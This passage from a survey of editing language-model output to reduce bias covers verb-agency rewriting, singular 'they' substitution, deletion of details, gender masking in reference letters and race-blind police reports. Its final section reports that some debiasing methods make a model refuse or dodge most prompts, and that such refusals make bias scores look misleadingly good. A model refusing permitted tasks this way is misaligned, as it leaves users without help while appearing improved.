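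The gap had reversed instead of closing. A coefficient as large as −62.6 suggests that a reader could now almost tell a character's gender from the verbs alone, which was far from true of the original scripts. Ma and colleagues describe the reversal as a success, and it does show that the system can change how a whole script portrays women. But the system overcorrects, much as Gemini did when it made most of its engineers women. It pushes every sentence about a woman in one direction and has no rule for stopping. An editor could instead rewrite a few sentences at a time and stop when the averages match, though women would still be only a third of the characters.

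### When Allie stops failing

PowerTransformer changed "Allie was failing science class" to "allie was taking science class". In the verb list, this is a move from low agency to high, and the new sentence reads well. But it omits that Allie was failing, which would make it false in a teacher's report.

Ma and colleagues knowingly accept changes of this kind. They argue that a system confined to paraphrase would only restate the bias in other words, which is why a synonym doesn't help the man with the car. They also want changes to be precise and no larger than necessary, but "taking" removes the one fact the sentence was meant to report. In the version with a supplied verb, Allie "was ignoring science class", which also counts as high agency. That verb makes her more active but less admirable, so raising agency doesn't necessarily raise regard.

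News writing needs a stricter rule, because a word swap must not change the facts. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) applies this condition to changes in how a news story is framed, including its loaded words and how it presents who acts. Changing "failing" to "taking" would break the rule, but changing "nagged" to "reminded" might be acceptable if the woman had spoken to the plumber only once.

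### Later work on agency

*To Prefer or to Choose?* (Stahl, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth, 2022), the direct successor to PowerTransformer, separates agency from power. Someone who begs an opponent for mercy acts, but has little control over what happens next. Agency and power labels in the verb list correlate only weakly (0.30). The system looks for verbs similar in meaning to the original, uses a classifier to judge each one's agency and power in the sentence, and boosts those that match both targets. The classifier is the weak point, scoring only about 0.5 out of 1 on both agency and power when the three levels of each count equally.

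Stahl and colleagues compared the two systems on sentences from film summaries, which are longer and more eventful than the everyday stories in the earlier test.

| | PowerTransformer | Stahl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reached target agency, by verb list | 54% | 45% |
| Reached target power, by verb list | 35% | 48% |
| Average rank for agency, by people | 1.96 | 1.67 |
| Average rank for meaning, by people | 2.15 | 1.69 |

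The ranks run from 1 (best) to 3 because annotators also ranked a third system, a variant of the new one. Each of the 450 sentences was ranked by three of the six annotators. PowerTransformer did far worse than its original 86%, but this test also included neutral targets, so the two aren't equivalent. The new system also had the advantage of training on film summaries. PowerTransformer scored higher on agency when measured with the verb list, but people ranked it lower. A verb list can't score verbs it doesn't contain, so a good but unusual verb gets no credit.

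A high rank also didn't guarantee a sensible sentence. One input describes Johnny, who is enraged at how Joe and Jake treat Ginny. The new system, when asked for high agency and power, had him "defend them", which on a plain reading puts him on Joe and Jake's side. Stahl and colleagues warn that raising agency could make a victim look like a perpetrator, and they recommend that a person check the output whenever people will read it.

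Sometimes there is no verb to swap. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) compares two model-written biographies of athletes. The man has finished marathons and is "always pushing himself to the limit", while the woman "enjoys sharing her love for dance" with her students. The difference is obvious to a reader, yet neither passage contains any word from the standard lists of agentic (active) and communal (caring) words. In Wan and Chang's tests, using such lists to label sentences gave the right answer only 47% of the time, while a classifier they trained on whole sentences reached 92%. The classifier's examples were sentences that ChatGPT had rewritten to sound agentic or communal, with labels checked by two people, and they were more clear-cut than ordinary prose.

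The 2025 version of the paper adds a repair method that also uses the classifier, which flags the communal sentences in a model's text so that the method rewrites only those to be more agentic. Wan and Chang report that this reduces bias more effectively and more reliably than adding an instruction to the prompt.

The instruction they tested, which told models to display no bias in agency across gender or race, is easy to improve on. They subtracted the share of communal sentences from the share of agentic ones, then compared the results for men and women. In ChatGPT's biographies of Black people, the instruction widened the gap in men's favour from 3.4 points to 18.7. In its reviews of White professors, a 5.6-point gap in men's favour became a 16.8-point gap in women's. These are selected cases, and the study's three models date from 2023 and 2024, but the results show that an instruction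 can widen a gap or reverse it.

Selective rewriting has the same weakness as the film experiment, because it moves text only towards agency. It corrects sentences such as "she cares for her patients", when the problem may be the men's biographies that never mention caring for anyone. Making men's texts more communal would close the gap just as well, and might be more useful in a reference letter for a nurse.

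Either approach needs a way to tell when the gap has closed. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of students who write with AI help, offers one way to measure this. It uses Wan and Chang's classifier to find the average share of agentic sentences in essays about men, then subtracts the average share in essays about women. An editor could stop rewriting when the difference reaches zero. This would have prevented the reversal in the film scripts, as far as the classifier can be trusted.

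The gender gap in some newer models lies less in verbs than in how certain the writing sounds. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) examined persuasive messages that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 wrote for particular audiences. All three used more words of certainty, such as "will" and "definitely", and fewer hedges, such as "might", when addressing men. Differences in high-agency and low-agency verbs were less consistent. A system like PowerTransformer would leave most of this difference unchanged, because its list covers what people do, not how certain the writer sounds.

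More agentic wording doesn't always help women either. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models acted as recruiters and rated job candidates from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.82 points lower when the job advertisement used agentic rather than communal language, while men's scores didn't change significantly. The wording described the job, not the candidates, so the result doesn't show that an agentic reference letter would hurt a woman. But an editor who made every text in a hiring process more forceful could put women at a disadvantage.

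Another option is to hide the signs of gender instead of strengthening one group's verbs. Soundararajan and Delany (2025) built GenWriter, which rewrites biographies to obscure the person's gender while keeping the content. It combines a language model with case-based reasoning, which reuses solutions to similar earlier problems. When they trained a program on the rewritten biographies to guess people's occupations, its gender bias fell by 89% for nurses and 62% for surgeons, with no loss of accuracy. Rewriting with a language model alone cut the bias by 44% for nurses and 12% for surgeons. These figures measure the program's bias, and a person reading the biographies might notice something different.

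## Replacing nouns and gendered pronouns with "they"

GenWriter rewrites a whole biography to hide a person's gender, but replacing a pronoun can sometimes hide it by changing only a word or two. "The nurse said she was late" becomes "The nurse said they were late", and the reader still knows that the person is a nurse. "They" can also replace a noun, as it did with "the crook" in the bank sentence. This hides the person's role and leaves the reader unsure whether one person or several did the counting.

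The gender edit is useful only when the model has supplied the gender, for example in a story about a nurse whose gender the prompt doesn't give. It can't help with "The woman worked as a babysitter", because the gender is in the prompt and the sentence has no pronoun to replace.

### Who yelled?

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the noun edit with a GPT-2 sentence in which a Hispanic man "said that he was walking his dog when the suspect yelled". They replaced "the suspect" with "they". The man seems to be only a witness in the original, but "suspect" puts him near a crime, and the edit removes any mention of one. With a pronoun, the editor also doesn't have to invent someone else, such as a neighbour, as a word swap would require.

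The drawback is that readers must now work out who "they" are. There are at least four possibilities:

| Who yelled? | For this reading | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| One unnamed person | This is what happened in the original. | The sentence no longer mentions this person, and "they" is more often plural. |
| An unnamed group | "They" often refers to people whom the context merely suggests. | The sentence gives no hint of a group. |
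| The man and his dog | They are the only two beings left in the sentence. | Dogs don't yell. |
| The man himself | He is the only person left. | The rest of the sentence calls him "he". |

Grammar also makes it less likely that "they" refers to both the man and his dog. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, found that language models, like people, favour a plural pronoun for two things that are similar in kind and linked by "and". A man and the dog he is walking are different in kind, and the sentence doesn't link them with "and".

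The unnamed group is probably the most natural reading. *Distinct ERP signatures for singular "they" and gender violations* (Morris, Snedeker and Prasad, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people read about an impressive in-flight meal, with no mention of a crew, and then read that "they" had presented it courteously. "She" in the same position produced a brain response that researchers associate with adding a new person to the story, but "they" did not, which suggests that readers linked it to the airline or its staff. If readers treat the dog-walking sentence the same way, one suspect becomes several people yelling, perhaps at the man. "Someone yelled" would be a better repair because it is just as vague about the person's role but keeps the number at one.

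Lyu and colleagues published only this one example of the noun edit and did not test it on readers. The systems that automate pronoun substitution deal with gender instead.

### Turning "he" into "they" by rule

Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *They, Them, Theirs*, wrote a program that rewrites English sentences about one person with singular "they". A simple search and replace would fail because some pronouns have more than one counterpart. "Her" becomes "their" in "This is her pen" but "them" in "This pen belongs to her". Some verbs must change as well, but only those whose subject is "he" or "she". The program therefore combines three tools, which would treat "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up" as follows:

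1. Fixed replacements change "he" to "they" and "fireman", which is on a short list of gendered nouns, to "firefighter". The sentence is now "His dream is to be a firefighter when they grows up."
2. A parser finds the subject of each verb in the original sentence. The subject of "is" is "dream", so "is" stays. The subject of "grows" is "he", so "grows" becomes "grow".
3. "His" could become "their" or "theirs". The program writes out both versions, scores them with GPT-2, and keeps the one with the lower perplexity.

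The result is "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up." Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(word | earlier words))

N is the number of words, and Σ is the sum over all of them. If the model gave every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. "Theirs dream is" is a very unlikely way to begin a sentence, so that version gets a higher perplexity and is not chosen.

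Parser errors can make the rules produce ungrammatical sentences. For example, the rules turned "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark" into "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark", because the parser failed to connect "dances" with "she".

Sun and colleagues also trained a model to do the whole rewrite in one step. Few texts exist in both a gendered and a neutral version, so they made pairs by running the program on 15 million gendered sentences from Wikipedia. The trained model handled "dances" correctly, although its training examples were produced by the same program's rules. It made new errors, such as "theirjob" for "their job", and nearly half of its mistakes involved spaces, emojis and other rare symbols.

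In *NeuTral Rewriter*, Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021) took a similar approach. Their program uses a parser to choose between "their" and "them", and a grammar checker to correct the verbs. They then trained a model on about 2.3 million Reddit sentences that the program had rewritten.

Both teams measured the word error rate. This is the number of words that someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the correct version.

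| Test sentences | No edit | Rules | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: 500 from social media, news, films and jokes | 12.40% | 0.63% | 0.99% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues: 3,167 artificial sentences | 8.76% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues: 500 from subtitles | 14.09% | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues: 500 from Reddit | 11.02% | 0.52% | 0.02% |

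These low error rates make the methods look better than they are, because most words in a sentence don't need to change. Leaving Sun and colleagues' sentences unedited gives an error rate of only 12.40%. Their rules leave about 5% of that error, and their trained model leaves about 8%.

In the NeuTral Rewriter, the trained model did better than the rules that produced its training examples. Vanmassenhove and colleagues suggest that their rules gave the model cleaner data than Sun and colleagues' model had. They could not obtain Sun and colleagues' test sentences, so the table doesn't show which system is better.

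Both of Sun and colleagues' systems made more mistakes on sentences about women. The rules sometimes had trouble resolving "her". About 70% of the gendered Wikipedia sentences were about men, so the trained model had fewer natural examples with "she" and "her" to learn from.

### Sentences with two people

A rewrite can have no word errors and still leave readers unsure who "they" are. Sun and colleagues excluded sentences with more than one person to avoid this ambiguity, and they warn against using their model on text that nobody has checked for it. Their automatic filter was looser, removing sentences that contained both masculine and feminine pronouns, so a sentence about two men could pass. "He told his brother he had won" would become "They told their brother they had won", and the winner could be the speaker, the brother or a whole team.

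The "suspect" sentence breaks the one-person rule too, but it would pass the filter because all its pronouns are masculine. The program would then write that the Hispanic man "said that they were walking their dog", which seems to mean that someone was with him. The swap also wouldn't make the sentence gender-neutral, since "man" already states his gender.

The artificial sentences in the NeuTral Rewriter's tests also mention two people, as in "The laborer handed the application to the editor because she wanted the job." "She" could be either person, though the labourer makes more sense. Changing it to "they" adds a third possibility, that both of them wanted the job. The word error rate doesn't measure this problem because the correct answer also contains "they". Vanmassenhove and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't rewrite the pronouns of one chosen person and list this as future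 work.

Experiments suggest that people often read "they" as plural even when they know that a character uses it as a singular pronoun. Ye and Arnold (2026), in *People Adapt to Personal Singular They Through Exposure*, told 81 students that a character called Alex uses "they". The students then heard ambiguous stories, such as one in which Will gives Alex some water and "then they put down the batons", and clicked on an object below a picture of Alex or of the pair to show who they thought was meant. Students who also heard 24 stories with a plural "they" chose Alex 27% of the time, compared with 53% for students who heard 24 stories in which "they" meant Alex alone. Readers of an edited sentence aren't told that a character uses "they" and get no practice, so they would probably choose the plural more often than the second group did.

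A program could check for such confusion after editing, but current models are better at interpreting "they" than at detecting when it is unclear. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, had 73 people and more than 40 model set-ups label uses of "they" from Reddit as plural, generic (as in "any expert worth their salt") or referring to one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with about 69% for online workers and 86.2% for a majority vote of the students and the workers who reported expertise in English. Some of the human errors came from the labelling scheme, which counted "everyone" as plural. Even so, a model may understand and approve a sentence that would confuse many readers.

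Hartmann also tested whether GPT-5 could identify when the surrounding discussion was needed to determine who "they" referred to. When instructed to be cautious about reading the discussion, it read it in only 14 of the 34 cases that needed it. Without that instruction, it read the discussion in 106 cases, only 28 of which needed it. A checker built this way would either miss most of the unclear sentences or flag many that were fine.

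### How easily people read singular "they"

"They" is usually easy to understand when it has only one possible antecedent, especially if it doesn't refer to a particular individual. *Bound Variable Singular They Is Underspecified* reports that people read "they" after "every" or "each" no more slowly than after "all", which is plural. In research that Morris and colleagues review, people also find "Every policeman thought that they were the winner" as acceptable as the same sentence with "he".

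Reading slows down when "they" refers to a specific person whose gender the reader knows, particularly after a noun such as "the man" or "the sister". This is a problem when editing completions of prompts like "The man worked as", where the noun gives the gender before any pronoun appears.

Familiarity probably reduces the difficulty. Morris and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people used to singular "they" while playing them sentences containing "himself", "herself" or "themselves". After phrases such as "every woman", "themselves" produced much the same response as "herself". After a name such as "John", the response to "themselves" in one early time window fell between the responses to "himself" and "herself". These listeners did not treat "themselves" as a gender error, but people who rarely encounter singular "they" might respond differently.

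### Does "they" weaken the male default?

Readers may imagine a man even when a pronoun doesn't mark gender. *Beyond She and He* (Jäggi, Gygax and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in Finnish and Turkish, which have no gendered pronouns. After reading about a person, participants still mostly chose pictures of men.

*What do they mean?* (Batista da Costa, Tenenbaum and Grandison, 2024), a review of research from 1970 to 2022, found mixed evidence from English. In one study it covers, "they" was a small improvement on "he". When children and students made up a story about a character, the character was female in 12% of the stories if the instructions used "he", 18% with "they", and 42% with "he or she", which mentions women explicitly.

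Two later experiments had conflicting results. In a study by Lindqvist and colleagues, participants read about a job candidate and chose a matching picture. They favoured men when the text used "they" or "the applicant", but not when it used "he or she" or the newly coined pronoun "ze". Jäggi and colleagues describe a study of scholarship applicants in which "they" produced no significant preference. Its pictures included people who looked neither typically masculine nor typically feminine, while the job study offered only men and women. This may partly explain the conflict, since the extra options gave participants another way to show that they didn't know the applicant's gender.

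Because of the male default, the effect of "they" depends on which pronoun it replaces. Replacing "he" in "The engineer said he was late" removes a stereotype and may slightly widen the range of people readers imagine. If the original pronoun is "she", the same edit removes a counter-stereotype, a detail that reverses the expected association, and may lead readers to imagine a man instead. A program that replaces every gendered pronoun with "they" makes both changes.

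### When the gender is known

A more serious objection is that "they" can misgender people, or refer to them in a way that doesn't match their gender. Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues note in *ProText* (2026) that this can happen when someone has explicitly asked for "he" or "she", and that it is a known slight against transgender and non-binary people. If a transgender woman's colleagues call everyone else "he" or "she" but call her "they", she has good reason to feel that her colleagues are avoiding "she". Even without that intent, the edit can remove an important fact, as in an article about the first woman to hold an office.

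The usual reply is to use the edit only for people who are unknown or invented. The American Psychological Association, quoted by Batista da Costa and colleagues, similarly advises writers to use "they" or rephrase when they mean a generic person, but to use a known individual's own pronouns. Sun and colleagues also say that systems should not guess anyone's pronouns. The reply works for a nurse whom a model has made up, because she has no preference to ignore. But the editor has to know whether a person is invented, since a model may put a real senator into a story, and whether the user asked for a heroine.

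An invented person's gender can also matter to the wider pattern of stereotypes. When Kotek and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite short texts, Gemini sometimes changed "he" to "they" without being asked. The published examples are a florist, a hairdresser and a graphic designer. The researchers saw this only where "he" went against a stereotype or the job had no strong one. The change misgendered no real person, but the florist was no longer identified as a man. An editor who wants fewer stereotypes should do the opposite, replacing pronouns that fit a stereotype and keeping those that defy it.

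### Neutral rewriting by large models

Language models can attempt this edit from a plain instruction, without a parser or a word list. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) asked two small open models to rewrite sentences in masculine, feminine or neutral form. Two annotators judged a sample of 200 rewrites and found that 98.0% and 93.4% kept the original idea, but only 85.4% and 86.9% had the requested gender.

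You and colleagues then looked for neurons, small units inside the model, that were active mainly for one of the three forms. Switching off those linked to the other two forms raised the success rate to 99.0% and 94.4%. But one annotator judged that 85.9% of the rewrites kept the original idea, down from 93.4%. The neutral form was the hardest to control, and the share of neutral words did not rise in three of four tests. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

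A later rewrite for another purpose may undo neutral wording. Kotek and colleagues told GPT-4o and Gemini to turn 640 texts into journalism or comedy. The models changed a person's gender in fewer than 5% of cases when the text used "he" or "she". When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, usually the stereotypical one. In some rewrites they also mistook singular "they" for a plural, turning a roofer into "these guys" and a neighbour called Mr. Jackson into "the Jacksons". The tests date from April 2025, and Hartmann's results suggest that newer models understand singular "they" better. An editor who uses several rewriting steps would still be wise to check the pronouns last.

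The same problem can arise when a model continues an edited text, because the model may bring back the gender that an editor removed. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (Bartl, Murphy and Leavy, 2025) gave models openings such as "The athlete was waiting on the steps" and measured the probability of each pronoun in the next sentence. In Qwen 2.5, the largest model tested, "he" was 88% more probable than "they" after a neutral noun.

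In languages with grammatical gender, changing the pronoun is rarely enough, because articles, adjectives and some verb forms must agree with the noun. Jäggi and colleagues explain that French writers can use "une personne", a feminine noun for a person of any gender, and continue with "elle" ("she"). *GeNRe* (2025) presents a system that rewrites French with collective nouns, such as "the army" for soldiers. For Italian, *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024) includes a test in which models may replace gendered endings with a schwa, turning "il professore" into "lə professorə". In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), a large model could find neutral alternatives, while Minerva-7B, a small model trained from scratch in Italian, mostly kept the masculine forms, so size seems to matter more than training in the language. Bartl and colleagues found that inclusive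 German spellings, such as "Akademiker*innen" for academics of any gender, made a German model more likely to mention women or use a neutral word in the next sentence, but "men" remained its preferred continuation after every form they tested.

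## Deleting details

Information removal deletes an adjective, a phrase or a clause from a sentence. Unlike a word swap or a pronoun, it adds nothing new, so the editor has nothing to invent. The sentence usually becomes vaguer. If most of the deletions are in sentences about one group, text about that group becomes vaguer than text about everyone else.

### Three sizes of cut

Lyu and colleagues define three sizes of removal and illustrate each with the same sentence, "The controls on cooperatives appeared relatively liberal when first introduced."

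| What goes | Sentence afterwards | Pairs in StylePTB | Average words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives and adverbs | The controls on cooperatives appeared liberal when introduced. | 4,863 | 1.5 |
| A prepositional phrase, such as "on cooperatives" | The controls appeared relatively liberal when first introduced. | 4,767 | 4.1 |
| A clause inside the sentence | The controls on cooperatives appeared relatively liberal. | 1,345 | 5.6 |

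The longest sentences in the dataset have 12 words, so deleting a clause usually removes about half the sentence. The annotators still gave sampled clause deletions a perfect average of 5 for preserved content. They were evidently judging whether the remaining words were intact rather than how much information the reader lost.

A parse tree shows a program where each piece begins and ends. It divides a sentence into branches, each of which holds words that belong together. Here is a simplified tree for a GPT-2 sentence that Lyu and colleagues repaired:

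```
Sentence
├─ Noun phrase: The woman
└─ Verb phrase
   ├─ Verb: walks
   ├─ Adverb: home
   ├─ Prepositional phrase: from the theatre
   └─ Clause: crying
```

"Crying" is a clause because it is short for "while she was crying". To delete a detail, a script finds a branch with the right label, removes it and everything below it, and reads the remaining words from left to right. Removing the prepositional phrase gives "The woman walks home crying", and removing the clause gives "The woman walks home from the theatre", both of which are good English.

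Deleting words by their labels can still produce a bad sentence, however. "He put the knife in the drawer" needs its prepositional phrase. The Penn Treebank also labels "not" as an adverb, so a script that deleted every adverb would turn "The man was not violent" into "The man was violent". The deletion in the published example changes the meaning less, but it still turns the claim that the controls were "relatively" liberal into the stronger claim that they were liberal.

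### The woman crying and the man bound for jail

Lyu and colleagues repair the theatre sentence by deleting "crying", which works neatly because no other word in the sentence depends on it. Deleting the theatre instead doesn't help, because the woman is still crying and the reader has lost a possible reason, such as a sad play. In a longer story, deleting "crying" could leave other details unexplained, such as a stranger offering the woman a tissue.

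It is less clear that the sentence needed repair. Many people cry at the theatre, and describing one woman in tears is hardly demeaning. If there is a problem, it is probably that the model describes women crying more often than men across many sentences.

The second example has a more obvious problem. GPT-2 wrote that an Asian man drove a black BMW "to the station to meet with an officer", and that this officer "would be taking him to a jail". The published repair reads "The Asian man drove a black BMW to meet with an officer." The jail has gone, but the officer remains, and most readers will still think of the police. Other cuts were possible:

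| What goes | Text after "a black BMW" | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| The clause about the jail | to the station to meet with an officer | A police matter, though he could be a witness |
| That clause and "to the station" (the published repair) | to meet with an officer | Probably a police matter, though the officer could work for an army or a bank |
| Everything from "to meet" onwards | to the station | A train journey |

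The third cut is the best. It removes a single branch of the parse tree, because the clause about the meeting contains the clause about the jail. With the officer and the jail both gone, the station reads as a railway station instead of a police station, without any further edit.

A GPT-2 model trained on StylePTB, rather than one of the scripts, made both published deletions. It may have dropped "to the station" by accident, since Lyu and colleagues report that such models often had trouble reproducing the rest of a sentence. Either way, deleting the most damaging phrase didn't remove the suggestion of crime, because several words contributed to it.

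### When a detail is unsupported

One possible rule is to delete any unsupported detail. This works well when the text has a source. For example, a summary of a police report should mention a jail only if the report does, whether or not the jail fits a stereotype. An editor can likewise check a biography against the facts of the person's life.

An open-ended completion has no source text to check its details against. The prompt "The Asian man" supports neither the jail nor the BMW, so an editor who deleted every unsupported detail would delete the entire completion. Some prompts can't be completed without an unsupported detail. For example, "The woman worked as" has to be followed by a job. Deleting an unsupported detail is safe because no fact is lost, but editors need another way to choose which details to delete.

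The editor also needs to know whether the detail ties the group to a stereotype. One test is to change the group in the prompt and count how often the detail appears. If a model mentions crying in 4 of every 100 completions about women and 1 of every 100 about men, but mentions theatres equally often for both, only the crying depends on the group. Counting isn't enough, because pregnancy would also appear more often in completions about women, and nobody needs to delete it. The second test is to ask people whether the association demeans or confines the group. The StereoTales study applied both tests, but an editor who has a single sentence and no counts can use only the second.

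A detail supported by a source should normally stay, even if it fits a stereotype. For example, if a witness saw a woman leave a theatre in tears, deleting "in tears" would make the witness statement inaccurate.

### Deleting the group instead

A stereotype links a group to a detail, so an editor who can't remove a true detail may be able to remove the mention of the group instead. For example, a reference letter has to describe what a student did, but an admissions committee doesn't need to know the student's gender.

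He, Majumder and McAuley (2021), in *Detect and Perturb*, built a system called DEPEN for this purpose. They had 29,170 reference letters for applicants to a graduate programme in computer science. The system works in four steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict an applicant's gender from a sentence in a letter.
2. Rank the words of a new sentence by how heavily the classifier weighs them, and blank out the top few percent.
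3. Give the blanked sentence to a second model, which has learned to restore such sentences.
4. While that model writes, adjust its internal state so that the classifier can no longer tell the gender.

The last step is necessary because the second model learned from ordinary letters and tends to put a gender back. DEPEN measures how far the text is from neutral with

L = −Σ (1/C) × log P(group | sentence)

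C is the number of groups, and Σ sums over them. With two genders, L is lowest, at 0.69, when the classifier gives each a probability of 0.5, and rises to 1.20 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The system alternates between changing the internal state to reduce L and letting the model continue, which keeps the text fluent.

In one letter, a student's teaching "made this lovely girl really popular in classroom". Fixed replacement rules produced "lovely person", which still sounds like a description of a woman. Blanking and restoring without the fourth step produced "young man". The full system produced "made this young student really shine in classroom". It also changed "Her course" to "This course", which removed the detail that the student taught it.

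| System | Accuracy of gender classifier | Word overlap with original (0 to 1) | Accuracy of predicting admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original letters | 92% | 1.00 | 63.2% |
| Fixed replacement rules | 74% | 0.88 | 63.3% |
| DEPEN without step 4 | 75% | 0.44 | 61.7% |
| DEPEN without blanking | 50% | 0.08 | 58.7% |
| DEPEN | 52% | 0.64 | 63.0% |

After DEPEN rewrote the letters, the classifier identified gender little better than chance. This result is partly built in, because a gender classifier both guides the rewriting and evaluates it. The admission column is a weak test of whether the letters kept their useful content. Without blanking, the system wrote sentences that had almost nothing in common with the originals, yet the score fell by less than five points. Nationality was harder to hide than gender. With four groups, the classifier's accuracy fell from 75% to 52%, still well above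 the 25% expected from random guessing.

He and colleagues warn that removing bias may also remove meaningful information or subtly change what a sentence says. They recommend the system for settings where someone can check the output, such as when a letter writer is revising a draft.

GenWriter, described in Soundararajan's *Reducing Gender Cues in Biographies through Text Rewriting using GenWriter*, borrows sentences instead of blanking words. It starts from a library of 500 biographies, half about men and half about women, in which GPT-4o has replaced names, places, dates and pronouns with placeholders. To rewrite a sentence about a woman's education, GenWriter finds the most similar sentence about a man's education and fills its placeholders with the woman's details. If no sentence is similar enough, it keeps the original.

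The edited sentence therefore has her name and pronouns again, so a reader can still see that she is a woman. GenWriter mainly removes differences in how people write about women and men. It may also delete details that don't fit the borrowed sentence, even if they are true and have nothing to do with gender.

GenWriter reduced bias by large percentages, but the original gaps were modest. When the program learned from the original biographies, it recognized female nurses 9 percentage points more often than male nurses, and rewriting the biographies cut this gap to 1 point. For surgeons, an 8-point gap in men's favour fell to 3. The program also had only 300 rewritten biographies to learn from.

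Both systems target cues that are often concentrated in a few words. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, studied a trait that runs through a whole text. They asked GPT-4 to hide whether 2,000 Amazon reviews were positive or negative while keeping everything else. In its best set-up, GPT-4 listed the revealing passages and then rewrote the review without them. A classifier trained on the rewritten reviews still identified the opinion 76% of the time, down from 89% for the originals. Three people who followed the same two steps on a smaller sample reduced the classifier's accuracy only to 80%.

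That result may apply only to opinions, which are hard to separate from the rest of a review. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues expect names and addresses to be easier to remove. A stereotype that depends on one clause should also be easier to remove than one that depends on the tone of a whole story.

### Masking race in police reports

The largest practical use of this kind of deletion is in criminal justice. American prosecutors read police reports to decide whether to charge suspects. Race-blind charging uses software to hide race from prosecutors during a first reading. This is the opposite of the repair to the BMW sentence, because it keeps the alleged crime and hides the group.

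*Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) tested such a system in one large district attorney's office. The system masked race, hair and eye colour, locations, and the names of police officers and other people. It gave each masked person their own label, such as "Victim 1", and used it throughout the report. These labels hide a person's identity without the confusion that "they" can cause, but would look strange in a story.

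The researchers tested whether readers could still infer race by asking a member of their own team to guess which of about 400 cases involved a Black suspect. They also trained programs to guess. They scored the guesses by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with a Black suspect gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1.

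| Who guessed | Information available | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Everything except the stated race | 0.92 |
| Program | Masked report | 0.75 |
| Person | Two masked reports at a time | 0.70 |
| Person | One masked report at a time | 0.65 |
| Program | Alleged crime only | 0.63 |

So the reader could still infer race, but only slightly better than a program that knew just the alleged crime, and the difference may be due to chance. The program that read the masked reports did better, which means that subtler cues remained. Results from one reader are also weak evidence. This reader knew the area's police reports, but a prosecutor with decades of local experience might recognize more.

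A California law passed in 2022 now requires race-blind charging. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) examined the law and bc2, a newer masking system they developed. Prosecutors used bc2 on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The law requires offices to hide race, names and skin colour, and bc2 also hides locations and hair and eye colour. In a test, 3.3% of reports from 88 jurisdictions still contained something the law requires offices to hide.

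Walia and colleagues used language models in place of people to study what readers can infer. A model rated the clues in 1,445 reports, such as clothing, neighbourhood and way of speaking, and a statistical program used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was White. For comparisons within the same county, the AUC was 0.82 with all the clues, 0.70 without those that the law covers and 0.63 without those that bc2 covers. The county's population, the alleged offence and a few basic features of the report gave 0.53 on their own. These figures assume that the software hides everything it is meant to hide, and they don't show what a prosecutor would guess.

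Some clues to race stay in the text on purpose. For example, a victim's exact words may matter to a case even if they are in African-American Vernacular English, which could reveal race. Hiding race can also lead readers to assume one. Walia and colleagues warn that where most suspects belong to one group, a prosecutor may assume that everyone whose race is hidden does too, much as readers of "they" may imagine a man.

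The masking software compares each masked report with the original and rejects the masked version if more than about a tenth of the characters differ, not counting the expected labels. This catches many invented or missing details. An editor of open-ended completions cannot use this check, because a completion like the one about the man in the BMW has no original to compare it with.

### Who ends up with less detail

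Removing personal details may change how readers treat a person. In the 2021 test, prosecutors favoured charges in 68% of cases after reading the masked report, but charged only 57% after seeing the full file. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that the masked text may have made suspects seem less like people. They also suggest that prosecutors may have expected the full file to contain more evidence, or may have leaned towards charging when unsure. The trial plan registered in *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023) covers about 49,000 cases and includes a test of whether missing names and neighbourhoods reduce empathy and raise charging rates. Walia and colleagues mention a recently completed trial of race-blind charging but give no results.

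Deletion can also make a bias score misleadingly good. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues point out that an empty text hides any trait perfectly. A refusal is close to an empty text, and some methods of reducing bias produce many refusals. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions for language models based on five techniques that psychologists use against prejudice, such as picturing someone who defies the stereotype. They trained models to use the techniques, added them to the prompt, or had the model use them to revise its first answer.

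In one open-ended test, a small Llama model continued 50 prompts with each method, and GPT-5.5 scored the results. Harm ran from 0 to 6, and refusal and specificity from 0 to 2. Here are the versions without a worked example in the prompt:

| Method | Harm | Refusal | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.96 | 0.10 | 1.66 |
| Training | 0.76 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| Revision | 0.76 | 0.34 | 1.24 |
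| Instructions in the prompt | 0.08 | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| Training and revision | 0.10 | 1.94 | 0.14 |

Under the two methods with the lowest harm scores, the model mostly refused or dodged the task and gave few specific details. Raj and colleagues argue that their methods preserve a model's usefulness because they don't work by suppressing output. The results for training alone fit that argument, though the reduction in harm is small for a sample of 50. Training combined with revision did very well on the paper's main benchmarks, where the model mostly chose between given answers, but its results here don't fit the argument.

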